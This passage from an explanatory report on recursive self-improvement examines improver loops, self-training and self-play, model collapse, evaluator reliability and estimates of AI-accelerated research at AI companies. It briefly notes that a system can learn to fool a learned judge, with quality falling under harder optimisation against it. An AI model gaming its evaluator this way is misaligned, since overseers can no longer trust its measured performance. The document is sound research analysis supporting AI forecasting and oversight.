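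Testing on more tasks doesn't reduce the variation between runs. An improver that gets lucky early in one run may end up with a much better scaffold than it would in another. Three DGM runs on Polyglot had a standard deviation of 2.3 points. If runs in the example varied that much, getting the standard error down to 0.3 points would take about 118 runs of each improver, even if every final scaffold were measured perfectly. Each of those runs could be long, since the DGM's main run took two weeks.

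Comparing improvers that are further apart in capability requires less data. The DGM's best agent solved 2.5 times as many SWE-bench tasks as its first. If *r* were 0.43, an improver 2.5 times as capable would gain 8.9 points where the old one gained 6.0. This difference is almost five times as large as before, so the number of tasks or runs needed falls by a factor of about 23. But the result is an average over a wide range of capability, and *r* may have changed within it.

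Freezing the model makes it hard to get improvers that differ widely in ability, because the scaffold only partly determines how able an improver is. Researchers could widen the range by using a stronger model for one of the improvers. This would measure how much a better improver matters, but not how much the loop improves its own improver. Feedback in a frozen loop is weak if either effect is small.

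### Percentages, odds and costs

All these values of *r* also depend on the units. Benchmark percentages have a ceiling, so each added point is harder to gain near the top. Statisticians often use *log-odds* instead, which are the natural logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures. Rising from 40% to 46% adds 0.25 to the log-odds, while rising from 90% to 96% adds 0.98.

Changing units can make a slowdown look like an acceleration. If a scaffold's score rises from 90% to 94% and then to 97%, its gains shrink from 4 percentage points to 3, but in log-odds they grow from 0.55 to 0.72. Without an independent reason to prefer one scale, we can't tell from the data whether improvement is speeding up.

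In the worked example, the two improvers' gains are 0.245 and 0.269 in log-odds, still a rise of about 10%. But the improver's capability now needs new units too. In log-odds it went from −0.41 to 0, and a percentage increase from a negative number to zero is meaningless. In odds, it rose from 0.67 to 1, or 50%. With gains in log-odds and capability in odds, *r* is 0.23, about half the value calculated earlier from the same test results.

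Cost is a less arbitrary measure. Burtsev defines capability by how cheaply a system can complete a fixed set of tasks to a fixed standard at fixed prices. Researchers can measure improvement by cost too. If a new agent does ordinary tasks for 20% less, its capability has risen 25%. If it can raise the starting scaffold's score from 40% to 46% for $90 where the old agent needed $100, its rate of improvement has risen 11%, and *r* is 0.47. This method avoids the ceiling, but *r* can't be calculated when one agent can't reach the target at any price, and a different target could give a different *r*.

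### What researchers have measured

Few experiments come close to this design. Chen, Zhu and Zheng searched for the phrase "recursive self-improvement" and its variants up to October 2026, and examined 90 studies that described their own systems in those terms. Twenty-six claimed a better improver, and 23 of these reported some related comparison, which nearly always favoured the proposed system. Only four compared an earlier and a later improver from identical starting points with matched budgets. Of all 90 studies, just 22% tested the results of two or more complete runs, and 19% included a control such as shuffled feedback.

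An AI assistant did much of the coding for this census, and it made many mistakes. When a person independently coded a random sample, a third reader settled 177 disagreements, 174 of them in the person's favor. But another coder checked the comparisons of improvers separately, so the figure of four out of 26 is more reliable than most of the other figures.

One of the four is STOP, whose improved improver did better than the original with GPT-4 but not with GPT-3.5 or Mixtral. This suggests that feedback can depend on base capability, although all three models are old and a different task might give a different result. In MetaRSI, another of the four, the original improver added 4.9 points to a copy of a system and the updated one added 7.2. This is probably the clearest positive result, but it is weaker evidence about frozen systems because MetaRSI can also change training data and pipelines.

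Even MetaRSI's gains don't determine the coupling *r*. They differ by 47%, but calculating *r* from that difference also requires an independent measure of how much more capable the updated improver was. The coupling would be about 2.1 if the improver was 20% more capable and about 0.56 if it was twice as capable.

AIDE²'s ignition test has the opposite difficulty, because the two improvers it compared were very similar. Even the final evolved agent's grade was less than 4% above the production agent's, and the test used an earlier version of the evolved agent. If the runs started from 0.703, as the original run did, the production agent gained about 0.079. An *r* of 1 would then predict an advantage of about 0.003 for the evolved agent. Three runs of each agent were too few to detect that difference, so the nearly equal results, 0.780 and 0.782, are compatible with either strong feedback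 or none.

In robotics, Bai and colleagues tested why repairing a program worked better than rewriting it. They compared ordinary repair with a version in which the model inherited the previous program and could do its own practice runs, but didn't receive the usual feedback from the development tests. Most of the advantage remained, so it came mainly from inheriting the program. Adding the feedback helped a little in all three comparisons, which would happen by chance one time in eight if feedback made no difference. The model, its prompts, its tools and its method of diagnosis stayed fixed, so the experiment explains gains in the programs but doesn't measure any change in the system that wrote them.

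*Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement Under Human Governance* (2026) describes a frozen model that worked on improving the checks around itself over seven cycles. In each cycle, it could identify one flaw, write down in advance what would count as a fix, and test a change, which took effect only if a person approved it. Four changes passed. The third cycle failed after an integrity check treated files that were supposed to change as if they had to stay identical, and the last two cycles found nothing to fix.

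The two empty cycles at the end are weak evidence of diminishing returns. If four successes fell at random among seven cycles, the last two cycles would both be unsuccessful one time in seven. The paper doesn't infer any growth law, because the changes did different things and no common score measured them. The experiment is mainly valuable for its records, which include the failed cycle and the two empty ones. A history of accepted changes alone would have shown four successes in a row. The same person designed the rules, ran the experiment and approved the changes, so an independent repeat would be more useful than extra cycles.

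The broadest of these tests is *S3Gym* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026), a set of seven text-based games. Seven frozen models practised under lenient rules, then were tested with different random seeds under mostly stricter or harder conditions. The models could reuse either a raw record of earlier games or their own summary of it, with the same seeds and budgets in both cases. Summaries led to more sustained improvement in 25 of the 49 pairings of model and game, and raw records in 21, with three ties. Summaries tended to help when a short rule was enough, and raw records when the exact position mattered.

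Each test consisted of only three games, so the measurements of improvement are very noisy. One measure adds up how far a model's later scores rise above its first score and ignores any falls, so luck alone makes it positive. In the arithmetic game Nullify, a model that always had a 50% chance of winning would get about 4 on this measure without learning anything. GPT-5.5 got 1.0 with raw records and 7.4 with summaries, even though its average scores were nearly the same, at 0.545 and 0.576, equivalent to 18 and 19 wins in 33 games.

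Shi and colleagues also had the models predict the score of each move, and found almost no correlation (−0.010) between the accuracy of these predictions and improvement on the next test. They conclude that judging moves accurately isn't enough for self-improvement. That may be true, but noise in the test scores would push any real correlation towards zero, so the result is weak evidence that better judgment doesn't help. S3Gym does suggest that some frozen models can use their experience in some games. To measure *r*, the researchers would also have to save an experienced agent and a fresh one, then compare how much each improves with the same amount of practice on the same new game.

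## Training a model on its own outputs

A model that trains on its own outputs carries its improvements into every later task, including the task of producing more training data. The basic loop, called self-training, has five steps:

1. The model writes several answers to each of many questions.
2. An evaluator scores the answers.
3. The developers keep the better answers and throw away the rest.
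4. They train the model on the answers they kept.
5. The trained model goes back to step 1.

In some versions the same model also writes the questions or scores the answers. Training can then improve the questions, answers and scores together, which isn't possible with a frozen model, but it can also make all of them worse.

### Keeping the answers that turn out right

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied this loop to GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters. They gave it questions with known answers, had it write out its reasoning, and trained it only on reasoning that reached the right answer. The model couldn't learn this way from questions it always got wrong, so for those they showed it the right answer and asked for reasoning that led to it. They then trained the model on that reasoning, with the answer removed from the prompt.

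GPT-J started with less than 1% accuracy on two-digit addition and almost none on longer sums. After 16 rounds of training on its own outputs, it scored 89.5% on sums of up to five digits, compared with 76.3% for a model trained on 10,000 sums without intermediate steps. On multiple-choice questions about everyday life, GPT-J reached 72.5%, almost matching a model 30 times its size.

STaR needs an answer key, but Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) used the model's own judgment instead in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. Their model, based on Llama 2 70B, wrote four answers to each prompt and scored each one out of five. Training then made the highest-scoring answer more likely and the lowest-scoring one less likely. The model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, with GPT-4 as the judge, rose from 9.9% to 15.4% and then 20.4%. The model also became a better evaluator, as its scores came to agree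 more closely with human rankings.

The two rounds produced similar gains, but the first used 3,964 pairs of answers and the second used 6,942, so the gain per pair roughly halved. The model didn't improve at mathematics or logical reasoning. Yuan and colleagues expected the effect to level off eventually.

When a model is trained on answers it has judged itself, the gains can level off within a few rounds. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) reports win rates of 26.9%, 30.4%, 34.9% and 35.5% over four rounds of this method. A version that also trained the model to judge its own judgments reached 39.4% and was still gaining four points in the last round. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024), the score of a model that judged its own answers rose from 20.3% to 21.8% and then fell to 16.9%. That experiment used the same prompts in every round, which may have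 contributed to the fall.

### The gap between checking and producing

If no answer key or new text enters the loop, it isn't obvious where an improvement could come from. One possible source is that a model may recognise a good answer more reliably than it can write one. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, call this the generation-verification gap and define it as

gap(f, g) = J(f[w(u_g)]) − J(f)

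Here *f* is the model that writes the answers and *g* is the model that checks them. J(f) is the average quality of *f*'s answers, such as the share that are right. u_g is the score *g* gives an answer, and *w* turns that score into a weight, which could be 1 for "keep" and 0 for "discard". f[w(u_g)] stands for *f*'s answers to each question after *g* has filtered them. When a model checks its own work, *f* and *g* are the same.

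Suppose a model is right 30% of the time, and its evaluator accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, the evaluator accepts 270 of the 300 right ones and 140 of the 700 wrong ones. These 410 accepted answers become the training data, and about 66% of them are right, a gap of 36 points over the model's original 30%. A model that learned to imitate this data perfectly would be right about 66% of the time, even though the evaluator accepted a fifth of the wrong answers.

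What happens in the next round depends on the evaluator's mistakes. If they are random, the evaluator again accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, and every round multiplies the ratio of right to wrong answers by 0.9/0.2 = 4.5. But if the same wrong answers fool it every time, the model has now learned to write exactly those answers, and the evaluator accepts all of them:

| Rounds of training | Random mistakes | Same mistakes every time |
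| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| 1 | 65.9% | 65.9% |
| 2 | 89.7% | 65.9% |
| 3 | 97.5% | 65.9% |

Gains shrink in the middle column because there are fewer wrong answers left to remove. In the last column, the gap closes after one round, when a third of the answers are still wrong. A model that checks its own work probably gets results closer to the last column, since it tends to approve its own misconceptions, as it does when revising.

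Filtering also works only if the model answers the same question correctly on some attempts and incorrectly on others. Suppose the model always got the same 30% of questions right and the other 70% wrong. The filtered data would still be 66% right, but for each question it would contain only the answer the model already gives.

Song and colleagues ran this loop on school maths problems with four Qwen models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for models of every size. Some of the early improvement came from the two smaller models learning to put their answers in the format the test required, not from better reasoning.

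Base capability affected the size of the gap more than how long it lasted. The relative gap is the improvement as a share of the improvement still possible, which in the worked example is 36 points out of 70, or 51%. With some checking methods, the relative gap rose steadily with the compute used to pre-train the model. The gap in percentage points showed no such trend, and several of the smallest models had no gap at all.

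They also paired different writers and checkers. With the other model held fixed, a stronger checker widened the gap, while a stronger writer narrowed it because its mistakes were harder to spot. A swap test tries to separate the same two effects, which occur together and partly cancel when a model checks itself. The paired models differed in their pre-training, not in their amount of self-training, so the results don't give a value for the feedback coupling.

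The gap also varies by task. On trivia it was below one point for every model tested, which makes sense because a model can't check a fact it hasn't learned. On small Sudoku puzzles, the largest Qwen-2 model rose from 8.8% to 25.8% after filtering, while the three smaller ones gained essentially nothing. The smaller models apparently couldn't check solutions reliably, even though checking a Sudoku is in theory much easier than solving one.

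A model can also check its own answers without acting as a judge, by answering a question many times and treating the most common answer as correct. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) finds a positive gap with this method on three test sets. The method gives the wrong label whenever the most common answer is wrong.

### Models that set their own problems

A model that keeps training on the same questions eventually solves most of them easily or not at all. In *self-play*, the model also writes new questions, ideally at a difficulty where it can still learn something.

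Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had one model both set and solve programming puzzles. Each puzzle involves a program, an input and an output, and the solver has to work out one of the three from the others. Python runs the program to find the true output and later checks the solver's answer. If the solver succeeds on a share *p* of its attempts, the reward for setting the puzzle is

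1 − p, or zero if p is 0 or 1

A puzzle scores 0.875 if it is solved in one of eight attempts, and zero if it is solved in all of them or in none. The puzzles should therefore get harder as the solver improves.

Models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters gained 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points, respectively, on a combined measure of coding and mathematics. This training used no human-written problems, but the system did receive outside information, because each run of a program could return a result the system had not predicted.

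Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, went further and removed the outside check. Two copies of a model start out identical. One earns rewards for writing maths questions on which the other's answers agree about half the time, a sign that it finds them hard but not hopeless. The solver then trains on these questions, with its own most common answer as the key. Average scores on maths tests, from the *R-Zero* project page, were:

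| Rounds | 4-billion-parameter model | 8-billion-parameter model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 42.6 | 49.2 |
| 1 | 48.1 | 53.4 |
| 2 | 48.4 | 53.8 |
| 3 | 49.1 | 54.7 |

The first round produced 84% of the smaller model's total gain and 76% of the larger one's. Part of that gain came simply from practicing on self-written questions, since questions from a copy that had not been trained to write them still raised the two models' scores to 44.4 and 51.9.

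Larger models gained more than smaller ones in Absolute Zero but less in R-Zero. Neither result isolates how a model's capability affects what it gains from its own feedback, because a larger model gives itself better feedback but also starts from a higher score. R-Zero's larger model may have had fewer easy gains left, or its own answers may have been too unreliable to improve it further.

### What went wrong after round three

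Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning the Questions*, continued R-Zero for ten rounds. On their tests, the 4-billion-parameter model's score rose from 46.2 to a peak of 49.1 in round three, then fell to 34.6 by round ten.

A check of sampled questions using GPT-5.6-Sol, a stronger model, found that 76.5% were valid in round one but only 39.5% in round five. The invalid questions had missing conditions, contradictions or ambiguous definitions. R-Zero's filter made this worse because it keeps questions that produce moderate disagreement, which questions with no proper answer often do. Only 28% of the questions that passed the filter in round five were valid.

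To test whether invalid questions cause the decline, the researchers trained two copies of the model on 1,273 questions each. The sets shared 766 valid questions, while the other 507 were invalid in one set and repaired in the other. The model trained on the repaired set scored 49.9 and the other scored 46.5, so invalid questions explain at least part of the decline.

The questions had also become repetitive, with three types making up 59.5% of a sample from round five. R-Zero penalises repetition, but it measures similarity by wording, and it had split the most common type into 22 separate groups. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) similarly finds that R-Zero's question-writer stagnates early, around the time the solver stops improving, and that standard measures of diversity don't detect this.

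Li and colleagues' own system, R-Quest, first trains the solver to recognise invalid questions, using labels from GPT-5.6-Sol. During self-play it rejects questions that most of the solver's attempts call invalid. It also compares each new question with eight others to catch repeats. R-Quest avoided the collapse but still plateaued. Its best score reached 51.6 within five rounds and rose only 0.3 points more, to 51.9 in round ten.

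In one of their comparisons, the best score was 3.8 points above the base model when the judge of validity stayed frozen, and 5.5 points above when the judge kept learning. About 70% of the gain therefore didn't require an improving judge, and the rest may have come from the loop improving its own evaluator. But a tenth of the training data in every round came from the set labelled by GPT-5.6-Sol, so the judge might instead have improved by training on those labels again.

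Other systems from 2026 mostly use checks outside the model. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) describes a model that writes an optimization problem in words along with code for solving it, then reconstructs the code from the words alone. *Explorer-Zero* (2026) breaks long tasks into subtasks whose completion a program can verify, and discards tasks that the program can't verify. *CompassPlay* (2026) changes the reward for setting a puzzle to favour puzzles that would push the model's weights in the same direction as training on 32 maths problems with known solutions, so a small amount of outside data steers the whole curriculum.

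Outside checks haven't removed the plateaus. *Dr. Zero* (2026), which trains models to search for information, reports that performance peaks within about 50 training steps and that later rounds bring little or no benefit. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) reports that fast early gains are usually followed by instability, and attributes this to question-writers that increasingly write trivial or unsolvable tasks. There are exceptions. According to *SPADE* (2026), PasoDoble, whose question-writer draws on a store of pre-training text, kept improving past the point where R-Zero stopped. In *MM-Zero* (2026), a model that reasons about images was still improving in round five, when the experiment ended.

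### Sharpening and new abilities

Many of these gains could come from making better use of what a model has already learned. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) calls this *sharpening*, meaning any process that shifts a model towards the responses it already scores highest. The score can be a judgment the model writes out or the probability it assigns to the whole response. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a loop whose only reward is the logarithm of that probability.

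Suppose a model chooses among three answers with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. One simple way to sharpen this distribution is to square the probabilities and rescale them to total 100%, which gives about 66%, 24% and 11%. This raises accuracy by 16 points if the first answer is right, without any new information, but lowers it by 6 points if the second is right. Sharpening therefore helps only when the model's most probable answer tends to be right, and the possible gain shrinks as that answer's probability approaches 100%.

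This would explain why self-rewarding training didn't help with mathematics and why trivia showed no gap. Song and colleagues found another sign of it by measuring pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is right. Over successive rounds, pass@k rose when *k* was small and fell when *k* was large. For example, suppose a model answers one question correctly half the time and another a tenth of the time, and self-training changes these rates to 90% and zero. Its average accuracy rises from 30% to 45%, but with 20 attempts at each question, the share it solves at least once drops from about 94% to 50%, because it can no longer solve the second question.

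STaR's addition results are harder to describe as sharpening, because GPT-J could hardly add two-digit numbers at first. The answer key supplied information that GPT-J lacked. Zhao and colleagues compare their loop to AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength at chess and Go through self-play. AlphaZero started with random weights, so it had no hidden knowledge of good play to sharpen. The only feedback it needed was the result of each game, which the rules determined.

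Strictly speaking, even AlphaZero's training only made possible moves more likely. A language model gives almost every text some tiny probability, so it could nearly always have produced the answer before training. It is more useful to ask how likely the answer was. If a solution takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it will complete the solution about once in a million attempts. If training raises the success rate on each step to 97%, the model will complete the solution 54% of the time. If the steps also come up in shorter problems, the model can practise them there and get feedback, and sharpening each step adds up to what most people would call a new ability.

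Training on programming puzzles raised the maths scores of Absolute Zero's two 7-billion-parameter models by 10.9 and 15.2 points, while other models trained to code gained less than one point on average. This transfer between subjects doesn't show whether the puzzles taught a general way of reasoning or taught the models to use mathematics they had already learned. There are probably also limits on what self-training can teach. The survey by Chen and colleagues describes a class of search procedures that a model can carry out step by step but can't learn to do internally from examples of its own working.

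### Model collapse

In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that models trained repeatedly on their predecessors' outputs lose the rare parts of their original data and eventually degenerate. This *model collapse* can happen without an evaluator.

Suppose an idiom appears in 1% of sentences, and each new model learns only from 100 sentences written by the previous one. There is a 37% chance that none of those sentences contains the idiom, in which case no later model learns it. Using 10,000 sentences would almost certainly preserve this idiom, but one that appears once in 10,000 sentences would still have a 37% chance of disappearing. Over many generations the text becomes more uniform, even if every model copies its data faithfully.

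Mixing in real data can restore what a model has lost. If ten of the 100 sentences still come from people, each generation has about a 10% chance of recovering a lost idiom from them. Chen and colleagues describe theoretical work that treats real data, retrieval from outside sources and rewards for variety as different ways of replenishing the same diversity. They also report Hector Zenil's result that a model degenerates if the share of outside information shrinks towards zero.

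Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues are more pessimistic. According to Zhang and colleagues' paper on introspection, they showed that even a tiny share of synthetic data can stop larger training sets from improving a model. The case for mixing real and synthetic data may still hold, because the real data could keep each generation from being worse than the last while the synthetic data limits how good any of them can get.

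The other common response is to train only on outputs that an evaluator has checked, and Song and colleagues cite evidence that a reliable evaluator can prevent collapse. Checking protects accuracy better than variety. An evaluator may reject correct but unusual answers, which Song and colleagues offer as one explanation for the fall in pass@k at large *k*. R-Quest needed separate checks for validity and repetition. It collapsed in the later rounds without the validity check. Without the repetition check, it declined more gently and stayed above the base model.

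Perfectly checkable rewards don't always prevent collapse either. Chen and colleagues describe a study of code training in which the share of problems solved on the first attempt rose and then collapsed, sometimes almost to zero, even though tests decided every reward. The gradual loss of rare data can't explain this fall, since the model was trained to maximise a reward rather than copy text, so more real text might not have prevented it.

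*Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) measured how much outside checking was enough for one task, in which a model wrote Python programs and predicted their output. The model's reward for predicting was agreement among its own answers. A separate check admitted a program to the training data only if it ran and gave the same output twice. The researchers then let through a growing share of the programs that failed this check. At 5%, the gap between the model's agreement with itself and its actual accuracy in training rose from 0.16 to 0.44. Accuracy on a separate test didn't collapse until the share reached 40%, so a developer who watched only the test scores would have noticed the problem late.

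Companies still use synthetic data despite the risk of model collapse. Weston and Foerster (2025), in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, call synthetic data and model judges standard building blocks for leading models. Companies can combine them with human text, tests and fresh information from users, which is very different from training a model only on its predecessor's outputs.

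### Whether better evaluators produce stronger improvement

Chen and colleagues rank evaluators by how far a loop can trust them:

| Evaluator | Example | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Formal verifier | A program that checks proofs | Covers only formal statements |
| Execution | Running code against tests | Tests can miss errors |
| Learned judge | A model that marks essays | Is only as good as the judge, and a system can learn to fool it |
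| Self-assessment | A model's confidence or agreement with itself | Rewards confident mistakes |

The survey describes this order in the strength of self-improvement as a qualitative pattern across the papers it covers, not a measured law. R-Zero fits the pattern, since it relied on self-assessment and its gains soon reversed. So does a result the survey cites on learned judges, in which training harder against a judge's scores first raised true quality and then lowered it.

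Pu and colleagues' experiment allows a more direct test, because it varied the reward for predicting outputs and the check on programs separately. The model's accuracy before training was about 0.14:

| Reward for predicting outputs | Programs checked first | Programs not checked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Python's true output | 0.71 | 0.002–0.006 |
| Agreement with itself | 0.67 | 0.002–0.007 |

Replacing execution with self-assessment as the reward lowered the score by only 0.04 when Python had screened the programs. Without the screening, both rewards failed because programs whose output changed from run to run filled the training data, and even the true output of such a program was useless for training. When the researchers repeated the test in a small language where every program has one definite output, training with true outputs but no screening no longer collapsed, though it didn't clearly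 improve the model either.

The ranking can't be applied to a loop as a whole, because a loop may use one evaluator to choose problems and another to mark answers. A strong evaluator in one role can even do harm. Without screening, giving the puzzle-setting role access to true outputs made the self-agreement loop collapse faster, because the puzzle-setter produced cleaner programs and the solver could more easily agree with itself on wrong answers. Still, the successful runs all depended on executing the programs, so they don't show that self-assessment alone can sustain improvement.

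Some loops improve without an outside evaluator. Chen and colleagues cite one that filters a model's answers to unlabelled questions using only the model's own checks, and another that improves coding by training on the model's unfiltered samples. Both fit the sharpening account, but nobody knows how far such gains extend. On present evidence, the ranking is a better guide to how long a loop can run before its errors take over than to how much it gains in the first round. Even for how long a loop can run, there are exceptions, such as the code training that collapsed despite reliable tests.

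Comparisons between fields also make weaker evaluators look worse than they are. Mathematics and programming have proof checkers and tests, but they are also fields where models have seen a great deal of worked material. Essay writing has a worse evaluator and a less well-defined task, so the smaller gains from training a model on its own essays can't all be attributed to the evaluator.

The choice of evaluator depends on how much data it accepts as well as how reliable it is. Suppose a model solves 30% of a set of problems but can write only 1% of its right solutions in a form that a proof checker accepts. The checker accepts no wrong answers, but the model needs about 333 attempts to produce each training example. The weaker evaluator from the earlier example accepts 41% of attempts, but a third of those are wrong. If training taught the model to write 2% of its right solutions formally,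 the same number of attempts would yield twice as many examples, so the model's improvement would speed up the next round even with the same evaluator.

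## Measuring the feedback inside AI companies

When a company uses AI to build its next AI, the improver is the company's researchers together with the models they use. This improver changes over time, because the researchers start using each new model soon after its training ends. Within two years, the same company may do research with several models of very different ability, which allows a comparison between them that isn't possible with a frozen system.

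If a company's models start improving faster, the reason might be better help from AI, but it might also be more staff, chips or data. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and that the world's stock of AI chips grows by a factor of 3.3 a year. Companies probably spend more on data too, but they publish hardly any figures.

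### Estimating the return to research

The loop gain is the product of the return to research, the response of research effort to capability, and the response of capability to algorithmic efficiency. Researchers can estimate the return to research, λ/β in Jones's model, from two growth rates. Let g_A be the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency and g_R the growth rate of research effort. Extra effort pushes g_A up at a rate of λg_R, while harder ideas push it down at a rate of βg_A. If efficiency is growing at a steady rate, the two cancel:

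λg_R = βg_A, so λ/β = g_A/g_R

Cunningham and colleagues measure efficiency using a 2024 estimate that the compute needed to pre-train a model to a given level falls to a third each year. They measure effort by averaging the growth of human researchers, experimental compute and the compute that runs AI researchers, weighting each by its share of spending. These weights make sense if companies spend well, since a company that got more progress from a dollar of compute than from a dollar of salaries would move money into compute until the two were equal. Human researchers and experimental compute have each grown about threefold a year, and running AI researchers probably took little of the budget until recently. Effort has therefore grown about threefold a year, as has efficiency, which gives a return to research of ln(3)/ln(3) = 1.

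Ege Erdil and colleagues (2024) and Eth and Davidson (2025) produced the historical estimates that put *r* below 1 without help from AI. This means β is above zero, but the return to research could still be above or below 1 because it also depends on λ.

### A loop gain of about 0.6

Cunningham and colleagues define capability as e^ECI, where ECI is the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that combines results from many benchmarks. Across models, ECI rises by about 6.5 points each time the natural logarithm of training compute rises by 1, so the elasticity of capability to compute is about 6.5. If better algorithms act exactly like more compute, the elasticity to efficiency is the same, and tripling efficiency adds about 7 points to ECI.

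Growth then accelerates by itself if

1 × m × 6.5 > 1

where *m* is the elasticity of research effort to capability. It has to exceed about 0.15, which means that each ECI point has to add roughly 15% to research effort. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

Opus 4.8 also scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies hadn't yet found a clear benefit from AI for engineers. In April 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Taking that at face value,

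m = ln(4)/16 ≈ 0.087

or about 9% per point. The loop gain is 1 × 0.087 × 6.5, a little under 0.6. To reach 1 over the same 16 points, the uplift would have had to be nearly twelvefold.

None of the inputs is firm. The table keeps the fourfold uplift and threefold growth in research effort, but replaces the estimate of algorithmic progress with others that Cunningham and colleagues list:

| What the estimate covers | Progress per year | Return to research | Loop gain |
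| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-training, small models | 1.5x | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Pre-training, leading models | 2.5x | 0.83 | 0.47 |
| Pre-training, used in the calibration | 3x | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| All of training, 2025 estimate | 3.5x | 1.14 | 0.64 |
| All of training, 2026 estimate | 10x | 2.10 | 1.18 |

Using one published estimate puts the loop past the threshold. But research effort may have grown faster than threefold a year. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If the cost of running agents averaged 5% of research spending over that time, the return to research would be about 0.73 instead of 1.

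The factor of 6.5 is the best measured of the three, but it relies on the assumption that algorithms help equally at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues found that this is false for the most important advances.

The 9% is the weakest figure. The fourfold uplift comes from a survey about Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are for Opus 4.8. If Mythos Preview scores higher, the calculation divides by too few points and 9% is too high. Uplift also differs from research effort, because research needs chips as well as people. Finally, 9% is an average over the 16 points. If the first eight points raised productivity by half and the last eight brought it to four times its original level, the recent figure would be about 12% per point, for a loop gain of 0.8. Cunningham and colleagues expect the response to be rising this way, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more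 than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

### What people think AI does for them

People are bad at judging how much AI speeds up their work. In a trial METR ran in early 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers did 246 tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reproduces the results. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI. They mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, so the slowdown is out of date. The gap between belief and result still matters because most of the later figures are people's own estimates.

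A second trial, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, had severe selection effects (METR, 2026). As AI becomes more useful, it gets harder to find developers who will work without it half the time, so the developers and tasks that AI speeds up most may have been missing from the experiment. In its February progress report, METR concluded that recent models do seem to speed developers up, but that this kind of trial no longer measures the speedup reliably.

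METR therefore surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, asking how much faster AI made their tasks and, separately, how much more valuable it made their work (METR, 2026). The median answer was 3x for speed and between 1.4x and 2x for value, depending on which of three wordings the value question used. Speed and value can differ because AI changes what people choose to do. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, even though the project hardly needed one.

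Even the answers about value are probably too high. METR's own staff, who know about the 2025 trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold increase on two or more of the value questions. METR could look at the public work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the increase. The respondents also weren't a random sample, since only about 2% of the people emailed replied.

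If the uplift is twofold instead of fourfold, the calibration gives 4.3% per ECI point and a loop gain of 0.28. But few of these respondents work at leading AI companies, so their estimate can't simply replace Anthropic's.

There are also good reasons to doubt the fourfold figure. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that, if the figure referred to the value of people's labour, AI assistance would be worth as much to Anthropic as having technical staff who, without AI, could do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. The post considers this very unlikely. If it were true, the post's median forecast for fully automated coding would fall from about four years to 1.3. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) objected that the company's internal survey was small and used coarse, badly framed questions,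 so it provided little evidence about risk.

### From lines of code to research

Code is easier to count than value. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors each merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing for himself, tries to work out what this implies for research. If researchers used to spend a share *w* of their time coding and AI helps with nothing else, the simplest economic model gives

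U = M^w

where *M* is the increase in code and *U* is the uplift in research output. With M = 8 and w = 0.5, the uplift is 2.83.

This model assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between code and other work, though the two may be closer complements or closer substitutes. Kwa's surprising result is that this hardly matters once the amount of code is known:

| Elasticity of substitution | Speedup per hour of coding | Share of time on coding with AI | Uplift |
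| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 23.3x | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91 |

If code and other work are complements, researchers shift their time away from coding, so producing eight times as much code requires an enormous coding speedup, which frees a lot of time for other work. If they are substitutes, researchers spend most of their day coding, and a much smaller speedup is enough to produce the same amount of code. The two effects nearly cancel, partly by luck, because they cancel best when code output grows by a factor of about 7.4 and the real factor is 8.

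The result is much more sensitive to *w*. Kwa uses 50% because it is roughly the median of what people he asks find reasonable. The formula gives an uplift of 1.87 at 30% and 4.29 at 70%, a far wider range than any in the table.

The code may also be less valuable than before. If AI helps less with important code, the uplift falls to between 2.33 and 2.66. In the 2025 trial, developers with AI wrote perhaps 1.83 times as much code for a task, though this estimate is very uncertain. Adjusting for that as well brings the uplift to around 2. Researchers may also write things they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand, such as METR's visualizer for task dependencies in a project, or spend longer coding because it has become fun. Kwa still thinks 2.5 is a reasonable central estimate, but notes that some of his colleagues disagree.

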